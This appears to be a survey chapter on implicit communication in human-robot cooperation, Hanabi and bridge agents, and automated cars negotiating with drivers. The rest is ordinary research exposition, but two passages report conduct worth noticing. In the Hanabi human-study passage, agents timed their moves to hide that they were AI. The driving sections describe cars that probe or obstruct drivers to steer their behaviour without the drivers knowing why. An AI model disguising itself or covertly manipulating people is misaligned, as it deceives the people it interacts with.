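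In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) solve the game for a Boltzmann-rational human. She is more likely to choose actions with better expected results for the whole team, counting each action's effect on the robot's belief. The robot interprets her actions on that assumption. Their method looks for a fixed point, where her way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting are consistent with each other, so neither has to reason through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

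In the paper's kitchen example, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot thinks she probably wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she had wanted salad she would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but assumes that she is acting as though it already knew the recipe. In that case she might be leaving the spinach to it, so it never finds out what she wants.

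In simulations with four recipes and β at 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human was pedagogic and the robot pragmatic, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's inferences and the robot assumed she would. The advantage shrank when she chose less carefully, to 70% versus 38% at β = 2.5 and 29% versus 24% at β = 1. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the approach to larger cooking problems, where pedagogic behaviour again emerges from the solution without anyone programming it in.

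The humans in these simulations were programs, and in each condition the robot had the correct model of the program it was working with. The figures therefore measure the benefit of mutual understanding, but not what happens when the robot is wrong about the person. Fisac and colleagues also point out that a game may have several fixed points. If a robot can fetch a red or a blue object, and the human has a red and a blue button, pressing blue could consistently mean "fetch the red one". The mathematics allows this, but people would settle on matching colours because that convention is the obvious one.

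### Mistaking one kind of actor for the other

Milli and Dragan ask what a robot should assume when it does not know whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may also walk on the grass. It watches someone take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who is not teaching, is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now gives a 1/3 probability that the grass is allowed. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, gives a probability of 0.

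Milli and Dragan then prove a general ranking. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff that the two share. In any such game,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with her. Second, a pedagogic person has adapted her behaviour to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person. A pragmatic robot with a literal person therefore never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person, and Milli and Dragan conclude that assuming a person is literal is safer.

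This conclusion goes further than the proof. The two mismatched pairs contain different people, and a designer can choose the robot but not the person. What matters to the designer is how much each mistake loses compared with the right robot for the same person, and the ranking does not settle that. Suppose the robot in the park can take a short cut over the grass. The short cut is worth 3 units if the grass is allowed and −1 if it is not, while staying on the pavement is worth 0. After seeing someone take the pavement, the literal robot takes the short cut, because a 1/3 chance of gaining 3 outweighs a 2/3 chance of losing 1. The pragmatic robot stays on the pavement. If it sees someone walk on the grass, either robot takes the short cut. The average payoffs are:

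| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The payoffs follow the ranking, but which mistake is worse depends on the stakes and on how many people teach. Taking a pedagogic person for a literal one lowers the payoff by 0.5, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 0.25, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice as long as more than a third of people are teaching. If the short cut is worth 6 units instead of 3, the losses become 0.5 and 1, and the pragmatic robot is better only if more than two-thirds are teaching. If the robot only has to say whether the grass is allowed, the two robots always give the same answer, so neither mistake lowers the payoff.

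The better argument for the literal robot comes from data. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the paths people took in the coloured-tile experiment and had them guess which of the eight combinations was true. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, even with people who were showing the task, the pragmatic robot did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one. When programs that followed the pedagogic model exactly replaced the people, the pragmatic robot did better, as the theory predicts.

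One reason may be that people told to teach do not always teach. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

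The pragmatic robot's guesses became no more accurate when Milli and Dragan let it assume that each person mixes literal and pedagogic moves, though this model fitted the paths much better. They explain how this can happen with a small artificial dataset of nine people, three with goal 1 and six with goal 2. Of those with goal 1, two take action A and one takes B. Of those with goal 2, two take B and four take C. Two observers both wrongly assume at the start that the goals are equally common. The first correctly expects people with goal 2 to take C two times in three, so he predicts their actions well. But C reveals the goal anyway, because only people with goal 2 take it, and on seeing B he thinks the goals equally likely. The second wrongly expects people with goal 2 to take B two times in three. On seeing B, he gives goal 2 the correct probability of 2/3, because his mistake about behaviour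 cancels his mistake about how common the goals are.

Human observers did not seem to have the pragmatic robot's problem. When Ho and colleagues told people that a path was a deliberate demonstration, they found no sign that this helped less if the path came from someone who had only been doing the task. People may have watched more carefully, or they may have treated this information as a hint rather than a certainty. Ho and colleagues also built a similarly cautious program, which starts out unsure whether the demonstrator is trying to inform anyone and infers both this and the safe colours from the path. It gave a higher probability to deliberate teaching when the path really was a demonstration.

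### Whether people teach machines this way

The participants in the tile experiments believed they were teaching another person, so their paths may not show how people would teach a robot. People do not always teach other people this way either. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), teachers who could communicate only by playing a game mostly played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. A teacher could have collected a single object to show its value, but the researchers found no clear strategy of this kind. Doing so would have lost the teacher points, whereas a detour over safe tiles lost none. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, because people risked losing 10 points to demonstrate the jumper tiles, although in that experiment 50 points depended on the partner's answer.

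Recent work on language models gives another reason for caution in interpreting what a teacher leaves out. In *Language and Experience* (2025), models learned to play games partly from advice that people had written. They struggled with one game in which people often failed to mention important rules they had discovered. A pragmatic reader who took each omission as deliberate would have concluded that those rules did not exist. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) makes language models the teachers. In some of its training problems, a simple rule based on reward picks much worse advice than reasoning about what the learner doesn't know. Such problems could also help to distinguish people who are teaching a robot from people whose ordinary behaviour happens to be informative.

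Milli and Dragan suggest that helping people teach may be more useful than building robots that assume people are already teaching. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried this with novices who had to teach a robot a movement in only eight demonstrations. Guidance from an algorithm that calculates which demonstrations are most useful improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill people practised and by 70% on other skills. The novices' unaided demonstrations must have left out a lot that the robot needed, so a robot that treated them as expert lessons would have inferred too much from them.

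## Card players who inform their partners by bidding and playing

Teachers in the coloured-tile experiment could make extra moves without losing points, but card players can rarely spare a move. In bridge and the card game Hanabi, partners want the same result, but each sees cards that the other cannot, and the rules forbid them to discuss what they see. A player can tell her partner something only through a legal move, which also changes the state of the game. Her partner already knows her goal, so he uses her move to infer what she can see and sometimes what she wants him to do. Researchers use both games to test whether programs can learn to communicate through their moves.

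In bridge, four players form two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards that the others cannot see. Before play, they bid in turn. A bid of two spades is an offer to win eight of the 13 tricks (six plus the number bid) with spades as trumps, the suit that beats the others. Each new bid must be higher than the last, and the final bid becomes a contract. The partnership that made it loses points if it wins too few tricks. A player can bid spades to show strength in that suit, but if her partner passes, she may have to fulfil the contract.

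In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. Together they build a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5 and score a point for every card they place, so a perfect score is 25. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared hint tokens. To give a hint, she points out all her partner's cards of one colour or one number. Discarding recovers a token. Playing a card that does not fit on a pile loses one of three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

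### More than the literal hint

Suppose the green 1 is on the table and the players have discarded nothing. A player spends a token to tell her partner that only his newest card is green. He can see that she holds no green cards, so his card must be one of the other nine. Only the two green 2s can be played next. If he takes the hint literally, his card has a 2/9 (22%) chance of being playable, so he would be unwise to play it.

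But she had other uses for the token. If she is six times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable as when it is not, the probability that it is playable rises to 12/19, or 63%, by Bayes' rule. If they have agreed to name a card's colour only when it is playable, he can be certain that it is.

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) describe two levels of meaning in such a hint. The literal meaning is "grounded" in the cards and would be just as informative if the player had chosen the hint at random. The other meaning comes from the player choosing this action over the alternatives. The partner can work out some of this second meaning by pragmatic inference, but the rest depends on a convention.

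### Learning to bid in bridge

In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained programs to bid in a simplified version of bridge where the opponents always pass. To estimate each contract's score, they dealt the opponents' cards at random 20 times and calculated the result if everyone could see all the cards and played perfectly.

Their method, policy belief learning, uses two neural networks. The belief network uses the partner's bids to estimate the probability that the partner holds each of the 52 cards. The policy network uses these estimates and the player's own cards to choose a bid. A bid's meaning depends on which hands lead a player to make it, and the best choice of bid depends on what the partner will conclude from it, so Tian and colleagues trained the networks alternately. They started with a policy that considered only the player's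 own cards. This policy bid 300,000 deals with a copy of itself, and the belief network learned from these deals to predict a hand from the bids. They then kept the belief network fixed while they improved the policy, and repeated the process for eight rounds.

The policy learned from a reward with two parts:

r = r_e + α × r_c, where r_c = D(x, b_best) − D(x, b_new)

Here r_e is the score for the contract and r_c is a reward for communicating. D measures how far a belief is from the bidder's true hand x, b_best is the partner's most accurate belief so far, and b_new is his belief after the latest bid. Because D is logarithmic, doubling his previous best probability for one card she holds is worth about 0.69. The weight α started at 5 and fell during training. The reward resembles the bonus that Milli and Dragan gave a demonstrator for improving an observer's belief. Because the reward compares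 each new belief with the best one so far, a player gains nothing by confusing her partner and then correcting him.

On 30,000 test deals, programs that ignored their partners improved faster at first, but the full method overtook them after about 400 training steps. Without the communication reward, the programs still learned to use each other's bids, but they improved more slowly in the later stages. The order of the bids also mattered. Programs that could recall only the latest bid averaged 0.065 of the highest possible score, which was worse than with the full record. All the programs had started from a policy that scored 0.038. Tian and colleagues were not trying to build the best possible bidder, and they left out the kind of rules, written for this version of bridge, that gave an earlier system by Yeh and Lin much of its strength.

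The bids the programs learned are easy to interpret. Bridge players often judge a hand by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack, so an average hand has 10 points, with 2.5 in each suit. The programs opened with one spade on hands that had 11.2 points on average, including 4.5 in spades. After this bid, the partner's estimates averaged 11.1 and 4.6. Passing was also informative, because a player with a stronger hand would probably have bid. The programs passed on hands that had 5.4 points on average, and the partner estimated 5.3.

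A pass meant this partly because of how Tian and colleagues set the rewards. If both partners passed at the start, they lost as many points as their best contract would have won. Without this penalty, the programs learned to pass unless they were very confident of their cards, so a pass would have revealed much less about the hand. The other bids probably look natural because a bid can become the contract, which discourages players from naming a weak suit. But both partners used the same two networks, so the results do not show how well the programs would have understood a human bidder.

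Tian and colleagues tried separate belief networks for two programs in a simpler task, though the programs still learned together. One program, the guide, was told which of three landmarks the other had to reach. It used its own belief network to predict what the other would infer from its movements, and learned to show the way by going to the right landmark. When the guide was not rewarded for communicating, the other program learned to ignore it and went to a spot between the three landmarks.

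### A belief that both players share

A Hanabi player choosing a hint has to consider what her partner believes, which depends on what he thinks she believes, and so on. Foerster and colleagues avoid this regress with a public belief, which gives a probability to each possible set of hidden cards based only on what both players know, such as the hints and the cards already played. Both players can calculate it and get the same answer.

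A player who acted on the public belief alone would ignore the cards that only she can see. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) therefore chooses a complete rule before each turn, specifying what she should do for every hand her partner might have. Both players know the rule, but only she can see which hand he has. When she acts, both update the public belief:

new P(h) ∝ P(h) if the rule prescribes her action for hand h, and 0 otherwise.

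For example, the rule might be to hint red if the partner's newest card is playable and to discard otherwise. Suppose the partner has at least one red card, so the hint is legal, and the public belief gives his newest card a 30% chance of being playable. A red hint raises this chance to 100%, even if the newest card is blue, and a discard lowers it to 0%. This is inverse planning in which the observer knows exactly how the actor chooses.

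A two-player game begins with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, too many to list, so BAD stores separate probabilities for each card and estimates the update from a sample of hands. A neural network chooses the rules and improves them over many games in which it plays both partners.

BAD averaged 24.17 points over 100,000 games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. The best hand-written program, FireFlower, averaged 23.37, and a network that used only hints and card counts averaged 23.92. The gain in points was small because the other programs were already close to the maximum, but BAD's public belief had about 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than a belief based only on hints and card counts.

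The rule in the example is close to one that BAD discovered. A red or yellow hint meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played it on his next turn more than 80% of the time. BAD also sometimes played a card that would not fit, apparently accepting the loss of a life to convey information.

### Private conventions and strangers

The choice of red and yellow is arbitrary. Another pair of programs might use green and white and score just as well, but players from different pairs would then misunderstand each other. BAD also needs both players to choose the same rule on every turn. They ensure this by sharing a seed for their random numbers before the game, which strangers have no opportunity to do.

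Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested 12 agents that had learned separately by a related method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play, where each was paired with a copy of itself, but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

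Strangers need either a convention they already share, such as an informal rule of the road, or a way to coordinate without one. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second option with a game in which two people each choose one of ten levers without conferring. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Two programs that train together will settle on one of the levers worth 1. But those nine are interchangeable, so a stranger has only a 1 in 9 chance of choosing the same one, and the expected score is 0.11. Strangers who see that the tenth lever is unique will both choose it and score 0.9.

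Other-Play applies this reasoning during training. An agent learns with a partner that follows the same policy π but has its labels shuffled:

choose π to maximize the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ

J is the expected score, and each φ relabels the game without otherwise changing it. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. If one agent hints red to mean that the newest card is playable, its partner will see a different colour four times out of five, so the convention is useless. Conventions about numbers can still work, because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game.

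Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while its self-play score fell only from 23.97 to 23.93. Training SAD to predict which of its own cards were playable, without Other-Play, raised its cross-play score to 17.65, perhaps because it encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally revealed. Agents trained with both methods scored 22.07 in cross-play and 24.06 in self-play. Other-Play cannot remove a convention that treats all colours alike. For example, one agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

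The method requires that designers can list the symmetries and that both partners have trained with it. It also makes no use of labels that people might rely on. If the levers had numbers, many people would probably try number 1, just as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to its best-known landmark.

Hu and colleagues therefore tested an Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with this agent and one with a self-play agent, without knowing how either worked. Each deck was used with both agents, but by different people. People averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

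The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee success with people. The Other-Play agent scored only slightly above the average of about 15 points that Eger and colleagues had reported in 2017 for people playing with a hand-written agent, although the players and decks differed. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes three of the agents that Eger's group wrote. "Outer" gives hints that add information the partner lacks. "Intentional" works backwards from the action its hint is meant to prompt, as a pedagogic actor would. "Full" does this too, and interprets each hint it receives as a signal to play or discard a card.

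### Building up from literal hints

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start with agents that take every hint literally. An off-belief learning (OBL) agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had come from a fixed policy π₀, but plans its next move assuming that both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. At the first level, π₀ chooses moves at random. A random player is equally likely to hint green whether or not the green card is playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green.

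The agent chooses its moves Boltzmann-rationally, with a setting T in place of 1/β. A move's value is the expected score if the players follow π₁ after it. The agent averages over the hidden cards, using the probabilities they would have if π₀ had made all the earlier moves. In ordinary training, how an agent should interpret a hint depends on how its partner uses it, and many different conventions can be consistent. OBL fixes the interpretation in advance. Hu and colleagues prove that π₀ and T then determine π₁ uniquely, so two teams can calculate it separately and still have compatible agents.

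A small game shows why agents need different assumptions about past and future actions. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess wins them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Agents trained together use the light and win 10. With strangers, they win 10 in about half the pairings and lose 10 in the rest, because "on" means cat to some agents and dog to others. An agent that expects its partner to always act at random takes the 1 point, since Bob might guess wrong even if he could see the pet. An OBL agent treats the light as meaningless but expects Bob to use what he sees, so it removes the barrier and scores 5 points with any other OBL agent.

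Hu and colleagues then repeat the process, using each policy as the π₀ for the next level. A level-2 agent interprets earlier moves as those of a level-1 player, who gives hints because they are useful. A green hint now suggests that the partner needed to know about the card. The rational speech acts model uses the same kind of recursion, but here each level has a strategy for the whole game.

The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. Here, unlike in the test with the board game club, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

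| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Rank Bot mainly uses numbers to tell a partner what to play, Color Bot mainly uses colours, and Clone Bot imitates games that people played online. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is weak evidence of how well it plays with strangers, because Rank Bot is one of the Other-Play agents. Other-Play scored only 4.05 with Color Bot.

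A level-1 agent scores about three points lower than Other-Play in self-play because it takes hints literally. By level 4 this gap has almost disappeared, and the agent also does far better with Color Bot and Clone Bot. With Rank Bot, however, it scores lower at level 4 than at level 2.

OBL is guaranteed to produce a unique policy only in games where players take turns. If two players choose levers at the same time, OBL is no different from ordinary self-play. Designers also have to agree on π₀, T and the number of levels. Hu and colleagues consider the results with Clone Bot evidence of coordination with humans, but no people took part. They also point out that people, unlike OBL agents, can adapt to a partner and introduce conventions during a game.

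### People and language models as partners

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a test, with people of varying skill, of agents designed to play well while staying close to the way people play. Participants played with unfamiliar partners under random usernames, and the agents paused for longer over uncertain moves so that their timing would not reveal that they were AI. The agents scored higher with this group than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience did. When the partner was also an expert, the human experts scored clearly higher than the agents, although there were few games of either kind. Many experts usually play with people they know and discuss strategy afterwards, so they may rely on conventions that a mixed group does not share.

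Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained programs on a large collection of human games to stand in for human partners in two- and three-player Hanabi. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that learn from little data, and kept the programs on their own system to keep the evaluation fair. Using the same partners for every test makes results easier to compare, but a good score shows only that an agent can play with an imitation of a person.

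*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play beyond rearrangements of the colours to other relabellings that preserve the average score of successful teams. Using 11 of these improved cross-play in all the groups of agents tested. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, question the usual test, in which researchers train one program several times with different random seeds and treat the resulting agents as strangers. They varied technical details to make 22 versions of an Other-Play program for Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 that played well enough with themselves. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions 4.85, so the usual test seems adequate for these differences. Programs from separate companies might differ in larger ways, such as which symmetries their developers thought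 of including.

Language models can play Hanabi without being trained on it. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in teams of two to five. The best, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23, and the best specialized programs score more than 23 when paired with copies of themselves. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) introduced a specialized program that reads the game as text and can play in teams of different sizes. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the program scores at least 20 in teams of two to four and about 18 in teams of five. The language models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

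Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game, because a model that has lost track of an earlier hint cannot work out why its partner gave the next one. In one version of the test, software listed what each card could still be, given the hints so far. When the models had to track this themselves, o3's average score fell by about 1.2 points, and the averages of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, each fell by about 3.7.

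Changing partners hurt the language models much less than it had hurt SAD. With their own notes, teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini 11.3. Mixed teams with one Grok 3 Mini scored in between, and in five-player games that stronger player raised the score by about 1.7 points. Ramesh and colleagues call this result preliminary because they tried only one combination of models. The models had not trained together, so they had no chance to develop a private code. They may have learned some of the same conventions from human writing about the game, but their modest scores also suggest they had less coordination to lose.

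Language models can still disagree about conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game with three colours, three numbers and one life, in which the yellow 1 was already on the table. Gemini 3 Pro could see that its partner, GPT 5.2, held another yellow 1, which was useless, and a red 1, which was playable. An earlier hint had identified the useless card as a 1. Gemini hinted "1" again, which pointed to both cards, and reasoned that GPT would play the card it had just learned was a 1.

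GPT instead reasoned from Good Touch, a rule many human players use, under which players give hints only about cards the team will eventually play. It concluded that both cards were probably playable and chose the older one, the useless yellow 1. The hint correctly identified both cards as 1s but did not indicate which convention Gemini was using.

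## Cars and pedestrians negotiating who goes first

Road users who meet at a crossing only partly want the same thing, unlike Hanabi players, who win or lose together. Neither wants a collision, but each would usually rather go first. They are strangers with a few seconds to decide who does, and they seldom get to talk, but they can watch each other move. A driver who brakes well before a crossing offers to let the pedestrian go first, while one who creeps out of a side street claims the next gap in traffic. Pedestrians do the same by hanging back from the kerb or stepping off it.

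*Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of implicit communication from earlier work on traffic by Gustav Markkula and colleagues. This definition differs from both definitions that roboticists proposed. Behaviour is implicit communication if it affects a road user's own movement or perception and others can also interpret it as a signal or a request. Explicit communication doesn't affect the sender's own movement or perception. Braking is therefore implicit, even if the driver does it purely to be understood. Looking towards somebody is also implicit, whereas waving, honking and using a turn indicator are explicit. The definition suits traffic because nobody has to establish what the driver meant. A car that drifts towards the next lane reveals a coming merge even if its driver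 hasn't noticed who is there.

### How seldom road users gesture

For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) watched people cross the road at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, including one zebra crossing. The speed limit was generally 50 km/h. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. They recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

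No driver honked, and two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, but 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. How the vehicle moved depended heavily on who had priority. At the zebra crossing, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the other five places, where drivers had priority, about 20% slowed and 10% stopped.

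The observers dropped eye contact from their list after a trial because they could not tell reliably when it had happened. Lee and colleagues instead questioned some of the pedestrians just after they had crossed. Only 27% reported using eye contact to show the driver that they meant to cross. About half of those in Leeds and Athens had used no information from the driver, and relied on things like the vehicle's speed and distance.

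People may not notice everything they respond to, so the answers are weaker evidence than the counts. The counts are limited too, because Lee and colleagues expect more gestures on slower roads, and in deadlocks or at close range, where people have to negotiate. A signal that is rare in ordinary traffic could still be what people use when movement hasn't settled who goes first.

### One encounter, second by second

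Schumann and colleagues, of Delft University of Technology and the robotaxi company Waymo, simulated how drivers can settle who goes first through movement alone, and how this can fail. Their model is a type of active inference model. Each simulated driver has beliefs about where the other car may go, and scores its possible plans by how well the expected outcome matches its preferences, such as making progress and not crashing, and by how much uncertainty the plan would remove. It makes a new plan only when enough surprising evidence has built up against the old one, which gives it a delay like a human driver's reaction time.

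In one run, two cars approach a crossing point on different roads at 10 metres a second. There are no signs, and the drivers cannot signal. Car A starts 65 metres away and car B 70 metres away. At first both predict a collision. B has to allow for A slowing down in front of it, but A has less to allow for, because B could catch up only by breaking the speed limit. B therefore collects evidence against its plan faster and starts to brake after 3.8 seconds. By 4.4 seconds A has detected the braking and expects its lead to grow, so it drives on without braking, and B passes behind it. B's early braking worked as an offer to let A go first, and A's steady speed as an acceptance, although neither program chose its actions in order to communicate.

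When the cars start at equal distances, they begin to brake at about the same time. In one run, A happened to brake slightly harder. This made B confident enough to go first, and A then slowed further, which confirmed the order. In another run, the two cars braked almost identically and had both stopped by 8.6 seconds. Each predicted that the other might set off at any moment, so neither moved.

Schumann and colleagues ran each starting position 50 times. A lead of 5 metres, or half a second, was enough for the leading car to go first every time. With smaller leads the trailing car sometimes went first, and with no lead nearly half the runs ended in deadlock. A stationary car is hard to interpret because its driver could be giving way or about to pull out. Braking early and clearly removes some of this ambiguity, as the robot arm's outward swing did.

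### Planning for the other driver's reaction

The simplest way for an automated car to deal with other drivers is to predict where they will go and stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that this makes a car defensive and hard to read, because it ignores the fact that other drivers respond to what it does. Their car chooses its movements with that response included:

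u_R* = argmax R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)), where u_H*(x₀, u_R) ≈ argmax R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

Here x₀ is the present situation, u_R is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the car, and u_H is the other driver's sequence. R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's rewards, and argmax means the choice with the highest value. The second formula predicts the driver's best reply to each sequence the car might choose, and the first finds the sequence that gives the car the highest reward, given that reply. The driver's reward function comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a form of inverse planning that estimates what people value from examples of their behaviour.

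Suppose the car could merge in front of a driver in the next lane. In invented numbers, merging ahead is worth 5 if she brakes and −100 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle predicts that she will keep her speed whatever the car does, so it always waits. A planner that uses her reward function predicts that she will brake to avoid a crash, so it merges. Sadigh and colleagues show this contrast on a poster for the paper, where the obstacle-avoiding car merges behind the human and the other car merges ahead.

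The calculation produced other manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Sadigh and colleagues report that real drivers in a user study changed their behaviour as planned. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), adds that the car was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

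The car backs up because a clearer way makes it worthwhile for the human driver to go. To an onlooker, this seems to mean "after you", but the planner does not model what the driver believes about the car's intentions. It calculates as if she already knew the car's next movements. The program for the legible robot arm, by contrast, modelled an observer's beliefs but not how she would act on them.

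This kind of planning also gives the car a reason to push in whenever it expects others to give way. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners which treat driving as a game between car and human were starting to make cars more aggressive, and that real drivers, who are not perfectly rational, will react to that aggression. It proposes making courtesy to the human driver part of what the car optimizes. It also reports that courtesy helps explain how human drivers behaved in recorded data, so a model that assumes people care only about their own journey is probably incomplete.

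Schumann and colleagues suspect that nested reasoning, such as "if I do this, she will do that, and then I can do the other", matters less on the road than researchers have assumed, though they accept that people can think this way. Many traffic models include this kind of reasoning. In Schumann and colleagues' model, each driver predicts the other's movement and adjusts, which is often enough to settle who goes first.

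### Edging forward to find out

With the invented numbers above, merging ahead pays only if the car is more than 95% sure that the driver will brake. If she is looking at her phone, she may not. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a car that tests this before relying on it. Its reward at each step is

r = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ × r_goal

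where b_t is the car's belief about the driver at time t and H is the entropy of that belief, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms reward the car for becoming less uncertain. The last term, r_goal, stands for its ordinary aims, including avoiding collisions, and λ (lambda) sets how much they count. To update its belief, the car treats drivers of each kind as Boltzmann-rational.

Continuing the example, suppose that attentive drivers will brake for a merging car and distracted ones will not. The car starts with an 80% probability that this driver is attentive, which is too low to merge. It could edge towards her lane and watch how she responds. An attentive driver slows nine times in ten, and a distracted one slows one time in ten. If she slows, the probability that she is attentive rises to 97% and the car can merge. If she does not, it falls to 31% and the car should move back.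 Edging over is worth 1.6 units on average, minus a deduction for the time and risk it involves. If the car had stayed in the middle of its lane, both kinds of driver would have carried on in the same way, and its estimate would have stayed at 80%.

On average, the car's uncertainty about the driver falls from 0.72 bits to 0.36. If she doesn't slow down, the uncertainty rises instead, but the car has avoided a dangerous merge.

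Sadigh and colleagues had a car probe a driver in three ways: nudging into her lane on a motorway, braking in front of her, or inching into an intersection. They first learned a general model of drivers from people using a simulator. To model a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions, so the model treats a driver who has not seen the car as one who minds hitting it less. This explanation of her behaviour is wrong, but the model can still predict what she will do.

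In the user study, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. In all three situations, the probing car identified whether drivers were attentive or distracted more accurately than a car that only watched, and the difference was statistically significant for both groups. When the probing car inched into the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it through. When it found that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed out of the intersection to make room.

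A simulator study of eight young people cannot show how the method would work on a real road, where a failed probe could cause a crash. The method also allowed for only two explanations of a driver's behavior. An attentive driver with right of way may hold her speed because she expects the car to stop, and the method would count that as evidence of distraction. Sadigh and colleagues add that probing may change the behavior it is meant to measure, since a cautious driver may become aggressive if a car keeps nudging at her. She cannot tell from the car's movement whether it is edging forward to learn something or to claim the gap. The study did not test whether people would accept being probed.

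The later paper *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) combines probing with influence. In its simulations, an automated car first tests how fast the driver behind it would like to go. The test is needed because she is stuck behind the car, so her speed alone would suggest that she wants to go no faster than it does. If her preferred speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres a second, the car heads for the widest gap in the inner lane and slows down in front of her until she moves into it. The car obstructs her to get her into a lane where she can drive faster, and she has no way of knowing that the manoeuvre is meant to help her.

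### External displays or well-chosen movement

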